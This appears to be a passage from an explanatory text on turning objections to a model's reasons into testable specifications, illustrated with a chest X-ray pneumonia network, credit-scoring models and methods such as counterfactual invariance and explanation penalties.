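| The decision about me is wrong | A person who can reverse the decision and didn't make it | The actual reasons and the data behind them |

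A complaint often combines several claims, so the first step is to separate them. A radiologist who says "it's only looking at the scanner" may mean that the network relies on the scanner, that the scanner has nothing to do with pneumonia, or that the network will fail when the hospital buys a new scanner. The tester can settle the first claim, the radiologist and her colleagues can settle the second, and the hospital can settle the third by checking how the network performs with the new scanner.

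## Writing the judgment into the specification

Once the right people have decided that the pneumonia network must not rely on signs of a portable scanner, somebody has to write this down in a form that a developer can work to and a tester can check. Often the dispute began because nobody had done so. The hospital asked for a network that detects pneumonia, the developer supplied one with a high test score, and neither mentioned scanners.

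Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when the statement of the problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. A radar operator who is unsure where a missile is can put a number on that uncertainty and calculate with it. A hospital that forgot to include scanners in its calculation has no such number for them.

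The gap can arise because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or because a notion like fairness may be too abstract to encode. The stated goal may also be a stand-in for the real one, as when a clinical system is designed to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think every system needs to provide explanations. They exempt systems such as those that sort letters by postal code or prevent aircraft collisions, either because mistakes do little harm or because people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in real use.

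An objection to a model's reason is therefore often a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, the objection "It's only looking at the scanner" can be rewritten as the requirement "the score must not change when only the scanner changes". A tester can try to check this without an explanation of how the network works.

### Why a test score leaves the reasons open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. It illustrates this with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data reveal this difference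 but not β or D separately.

If cases grow at 0.2 a day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2), or β could be 0.45 with D at 4 (0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2). Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 12% with the second.

Something similar happens with image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which sets chance details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

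They found the same problem in a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten copies that differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test images.

The pneumonia network's reliance on the hospital has a different cause. The hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, so training any copy for a high score would favor using it, and a new seed wouldn't help. A developer can tell which problem she has by training several copies and running the same stress test on each. If they all fail in the same way, she probably has to change the data or the training method. If some pass, she can choose one of those, but she should test it again on new cases, because the best of 50 copies probably scored well partly by luck. The result applies only to that copy, since retraining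 with the same data and settings could produce one that fails.

### When an acceptable reason costs nothing

The existence of many equally good models can help whoever objects to a feature. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four accounts of a murder disagree. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show it with data from the American credit-scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict who will default on a loan. They scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error rose:

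| Model | AUC | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models' AUCs are too close to separate them, but the models depend on very different features. If a regulator objected to the external risk estimate, a bank using boosted trees could switch to the additive model and lose no measurable accuracy. However, credit features overlap, so the additive model might get much of the same information from other features. That would be fine if the regulator objected because the estimate is unreliable, but not if the objection was to using the information itself.

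A developer who says "the model needs that feature" may therefore be right about this model, even if another model could do the task without it. The developer can train a replacement without the feature or search the set of accurate models for one that meets the objection. Rudin and colleagues point out that such a search can check a company's claim that no fairer model would be as accurate.

The search is practical only for some kinds of model. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), listing every good model is generally intractable. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster way to approximate the list, but only for small decision trees. Rudin and colleagues make their case mainly for tables of data with unpredictable outcomes, such as loan defaults. Nobody can list all the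 accurate networks for chest X-rays. A model chosen because it discriminates less in one population may also fail to do so in another, as research cited in *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) shows.

### Stress tests with a pass mark

The most direct way to write a requirement is as a test. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test. A tester can compare results between groups, such as women screened on different mammography devices. They can use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as X-rays from Indiana. Or they can change one thing in each input and compare the outputs, as DeGrave did by swapping the markers on X-rays.

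A requirement of the last kind might be that swapping the metal tokens changes whether the network flags a patient in fewer than 1% of cases. The tester then needs a pass mark. If she swaps the tokens on 300 X-rays and no flag changes, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a good network, with a true rate of only 0.2%, would fail this test 45% of the time. If she uses 1,000 X-rays and allows up to four changes, she gets about the same protection against bad networks, and the good one fails only about 5% of the time.

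Stress tests need cases in which somebody can make or find the relevant change, and they cover only the changes on the list. A developer who knows the list can train for it, for example by erasing every token from the training images. The network could then pass while still recognising the hospital from the rest of the picture. This is one reason to let parties with different interests write the tests.

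### Requiring that a change make no difference

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a general definition of what such tests are after. Let Z be whatever should not matter, such as the scanner. Let X(z) be the X-ray that a patient would have had if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

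f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

In words, the model gives each patient the same score whichever scanner took the picture.

A tester can paste a different token onto an X-ray, but she usually can't see what the same patient would have looked like on another scanner at the same moment. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what an invariant model must look like in ordinary data. The answer depends on what causes what:

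- **The label causes the input**, as when pneumonia causes a cloudy patch on the X-ray. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the scores should then have the same distribution whatever Z is.
- **The input causes the label**, as when the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful. If Z and the label are related only because something else influences both, the scores should have the same distribution for every Z across all the reviews together.

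Choosing the wrong condition can harm the model. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so a perfect detector would give high scores to about 34% of patients at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH. It would meet the first condition but fail the second, and a developer who trained it to meet the second would make it worse at finding pneumonia.

Experiments by Veitch and colleagues support this. They trained a language model to predict the ratings in Amazon reviews, after altering the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. A reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the first condition is the right one. When they penalised the model for violating it, reversing the signal changed 1.4% of the predicted ratings, compared with 2.8% at best for the other condition. In a second experiment, where the model predicted whether a review was of clothing, the wrong penalty made it more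 sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did. Models with the right penalty lost some accuracy on data like their training data but did better when the unwanted correlation changed.

Even the right condition is only a partial check. A network could raise some patients' scores because of the scanner and lower others' by as much, and the distributions would still match. A good network can also fail the check. If Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients are sicker than those at NIH, their lungs look worse, and a network that examined only the lungs would rightly score them higher. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their method discards more information than it should. They also leave the choice of Z to the analyst, so the definition can't resolve a disagreement about whether the scanner should matter.

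### Requiring a direction

Sometimes people want a feature to affect the prediction, and they know in which direction. After the pneumonia project found that asthma seemed to lower a patient's risk, a doctor might require that asthma never lower the predicted risk.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, show how to meet such requirements in models that add up a separate effect for each feature, like the one whose graphs Caruana's team could edit. They approximated the set of all such models whose loss, a measure of error that also penalises complexity, was within 1% of the best. In a model of diabetes risk, the effect of blood pressure jumped at a reading of about 60. They asked for a model in which the effect only falls as blood pressure rises, and the software found one in the set in 0.04 seconds. They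 also asked for two particular ways of removing the jump. The software found no accurate model that met either request, so it returned the closest ones, which still had a small jump.

They also used the set to check whether a strange pattern was real. One model of intensive-care patients had a sudden dip in the effect of a measurement called the PF ratio. Of 10,000 good models, 7,012 had a dip in the same place, and some of the others had a jump upwards. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell in that range, so the data hardly constrained the effect there. An expert could remove the dip while barely worsening the model's performance.

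This kind of requirement only works for named features, such as blood pressure, because it makes no sense to require that a brighter pixel raise the risk of pneumonia. The expert can also be wrong about the direction. People with diabetes often have high blood pressure, so a doctor might well have asked for the opposite of the blood-pressure request, and the software would search for an accurate model under either requirement.

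### Partial requirements and human performance

Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising pneumonia on an X-ray or a pedestrian on a street. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, who study the safety of driverless cars, have argued that engineers should still write down the parts they know. A partial specification for pedestrians might include the facts that they aren't five metres tall and don't vanish between one video frame and the next. One for pneumonia might require that the network can't rank patients well when their lungs are blacked out on the X-ray.

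Another approach replaces a vague word like "robust" with a measurement of human performance. Its principle is the title of a 2022 software engineering conference paper, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. A hospital could apply the principle by showing radiologists increasingly blurred X-rays to find the point at which they start to make more mistakes. The network would then have to keep its accuracy up to that point.

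The measurement takes time from skilled people, who will disagree with each other. It sets a minimum only for the kinds of damage that somebody tested, and it doesn't show which features the network uses. A network that relies on the metal token could pass every blur test, because the token is still easy to see in a blurred picture.

### Penalising the wrong explanation

The approaches so far mostly put requirements on a model's outputs. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put one on its explanations and built it into training. For a single image, their loss, the number that training makes as small as possible, is

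L = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₖ)/∂xⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

and for a whole training set, the first two terms are added up over all the images.

- **Right answers.** yₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the probability that the network gives to category k. The term is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1.
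- **Right reasons.** Aⱼ is 1 if somebody has marked pixel j as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The derivative measures how quickly the network's log probabilities change as that pixel, xⱼ, gets slightly brighter. In most of the experiments λ₁ was 1,000, so a marked pixel with a derivative of 0.03 adds 0.9 to the loss, and one with a derivative of 0.003 adds only 0.009.
- **Regular.** The θᵢ are the network's weights. This common term discourages large weights, which helps to prevent memorising.

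Ross and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that had scored 96% on digits without squares scored 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

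They also developed a version for people who don't know which features are wrong. It trains a network, marks the pixels that influenced it most as irrelevant, trains another network and repeats the process. An expert can then choose among networks that reach their answers differently. With the digits, the second network didn't rely on the squares, though a later one did.

If the held-out images contain the same misleading squares, the developer can't choose λ₁ by held-out accuracy as she normally would, because the most accurate network will be one that uses the squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

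For X-rays, the method suits a token in the corner, which somebody can mark as irrelevant. It doesn't suit hospital cues in general, because most parts of an NIH image can reveal which hospital it came from, and nobody can mark them all.

### Removing a dependence or hiding it

A serious objection to this kind of training is that it penalizes a measurement of the dependence, which a network could lower while keeping the dependence itself.

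A network could give a score of 0.9 if the token is brighter than a certain level and 0.1 if it is darker. For almost every image, making the token slightly brighter would not change the score, so the derivative and the penalty would both be zero, and a heatmap based on derivatives would leave the token blank. Yet replacing a dark token with a bright one would move the score from 0.1 to 0.9. Real networks change more smoothly, but Ross and colleagues acknowledge that derivatives can be zero when a network is far from changing its answer.

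Their digit experiment is a good reply for that case, because the evidence didn't come from derivatives. The shades in the test images were random, so a network that still relied on them would have made mistakes. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, ran a similar check. They used small pictures of clothes, each with a square that identified its category, and penalised a network whose heatmaps highlighted the squares. Then they swapped patches between pictures of sneakers and shirts and measured how much the network's certainty changed. The average change was 0.50 before the penalty and 0.15 after it. The penalty therefore weakened the dependence but may not have removed it, though the remaining 0.15 could also be the effect of damaging a picture.

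A developer who has penalised the token in the pneumonia network can test for a hidden dependence like this:

1. Replace the tokens completely, instead of changing them slightly, and count how many flags change.
2. Do the same with a second network, whose training images had tokens assigned at random. It had nothing to learn from them, so its result shows how much change to expect from the editing alone.
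3. Compare both networks on cases where the hospital is misleading, such as NIH patients with pneumonia.

If the heatmap is clean but the first network changes more flags than the second, the penalty has hidden the dependence. If the two networks respond equally to new tokens but both do badly in step 3, they probably recognise the hospital in some other way. Either way, the developer can't offer a clean heatmap as evidence, because she trained the network to produce one.

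### Contracts for explanations

A specification can also cover the explanations that come with a model. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* (Natarajan, Binns and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers of explanation methods supply a contract stating when people can and can't trust an explanation. This extends an idea from Alon Jacovi and colleagues, who describe trust in an AI system as trust that it will keep to a particular contract.

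An explanation that tells a rejected borrower how to get a loan next time shouldn't be trusted to reveal errors in the model. Natarajan and colleagues note that the papers introducing SHAP and counterfactual explanations didn't define what the methods were for. Critics then faulted both methods for failing to tell people what to do, though their inventors hadn't clearly promised that.

Their paper is a short proposal and doesn't test whether contracts improve anyone's decisions. A contract for heatmaps of the pneumonia network might allow a radiologist to use them to follow up a suspicion about a visible object, but not to decide whether a particular output is right. It should also include a testable claim, such as that the heatmap highlights the token in at least 90% of images if the network uses the token and in at most 10% if it doesn't. Several methods that Adebayo's team studied would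 probably exceed the 10% limit, because their maps also tended to highlight a tag that the network ignored.

### A specification for the pneumonia network

The following example is for a hospital in Indiana that wants to use the pneumonia network in its emergency department. All the numbers are illustrative.

**Intended use.** The network ranks adult chest X-rays so that radiologists read those most likely to show pneumonia first. Radiologists still read every X-ray. Nobody may use the score to make a diagnosis or allocate a bed.

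**Dependencies.**

| Feature | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of infection in the lungs | Allowed | Relevance |
| Metal tokens and other marks that staff add | Forbidden | Relevance and generalizability |
| Signs of a portable scanner | Forbidden | Relevance, because the doctor already knows the patient is very ill |
| The patient's sex | Not forbidden, because the lungs and chest may reveal it, but the last test limits its effect | Harm |

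**Tests.** An independent tester runs these on the exact copy of the network that the hospital will install.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Swap the tokens on 1,000 X-rays | At most 4 flags change |
| Black out the lungs on 500 X-rays, half of them with pneumonia | AUC no higher than 0.60 |
| Compare portable and fixed scanners, among patients with the same diagnosis and similar severity | Average scores differ by less than 0.05 |
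| Run the network on this hospital's own patients, 400 with confirmed pneumonia and 2,000 without | It flags at least 340 of the 400 and at most 400 of the 2,000 |
| Compare the missed cases of men and women | Miss rates differ by at most 10 percentage points |

In a dispute, the tester decides whether the network depends on a feature. Three radiologists who don't work for the developer decide by majority whether the feature is relevant to pneumonia. A panel that includes patients and excludes the developer decides whether it is harmful.

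If somebody finds that the network uses a feature missing from the table, the hospital may keep using the network for the queue as long as it passes every test. Nobody may cite the feature as a sign of pneumonia until researchers have isolated it and shown that it predicts pneumonia at two other institutions, among patients matched on scanner, ward and severity. The researchers don't have to explain the mechanism that links the feature to pneumonia, though an explanation is welcome.

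**Review.** The hospital repeats the tests after any retraining, before it uses a new scanner, and whenever it changes its rules for ordering X-rays. Every month it checks 50 new patients with confirmed pneumonia, whether or not the network flagged them, and suspends the network if fewer than 36 of them were flagged.

### Disputes that the specification settles

Suppose a radiologist complains that the network is reading the tokens. The tester swaps them, and 12 flags change. The network has failed, regardless of how good the developer's results from other states are or whether the heatmaps look sensible. If an administrator wants to use the scores to allocate the last intensive-care bed, the first paragraph rules it out. If the developer sends an update and says that only the random seed has changed, the hospital still has to repeat the tests.

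People may still dispute the intended use. An emergency doctor may say that she wants to see the sickest patients first, whatever is wrong with them, and that the use of a portable scanner is an excellent sign that a patient is very sick. The specification records the hospital's decision that this queue is for pneumonia, but it doesn't include a justification for it. The doctor would have to persuade the hospital to change the intended use, and the rule about scanners would then have to change too.

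The pass marks are also open to challenge. If the 400 confirmed cases include 200 men and 200 women, chance alone can produce a gap of about 7 points between their miss rates, which is why the limit isn't stricter. So a network whose true miss rate is 8 points higher for women would usually pass. A larger test could detect the difference, but the panel would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

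The hardest question is whether the tests capture what the radiologists meant. The table allows "signs of infection in the lungs", but the tests only rule out some of the alternatives and never check that the network uses those signs. A network that responded to old scars in the lungs might pass them all. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that it is hard to prove a formal requirement correct, and recommends that people from different professions write it together and seek agreement. *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI*, by Belle, Chockler and colleagues, reports on a 2024 seminar about how to make vague regulations precise and what gets lost in turning them into numbers. The tests here leave out the radiologist's sense of what an infected lung looks like, which she can apply to a new X-ray but can't fully write down.

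The list of forbidden features is incomplete for the same reason, so explanations remain useful after the hospital signs the specification. If a heatmap later highlights bed rails, the tester can check whether the network uses them, and the hospital can add a row to the table and a matching test.
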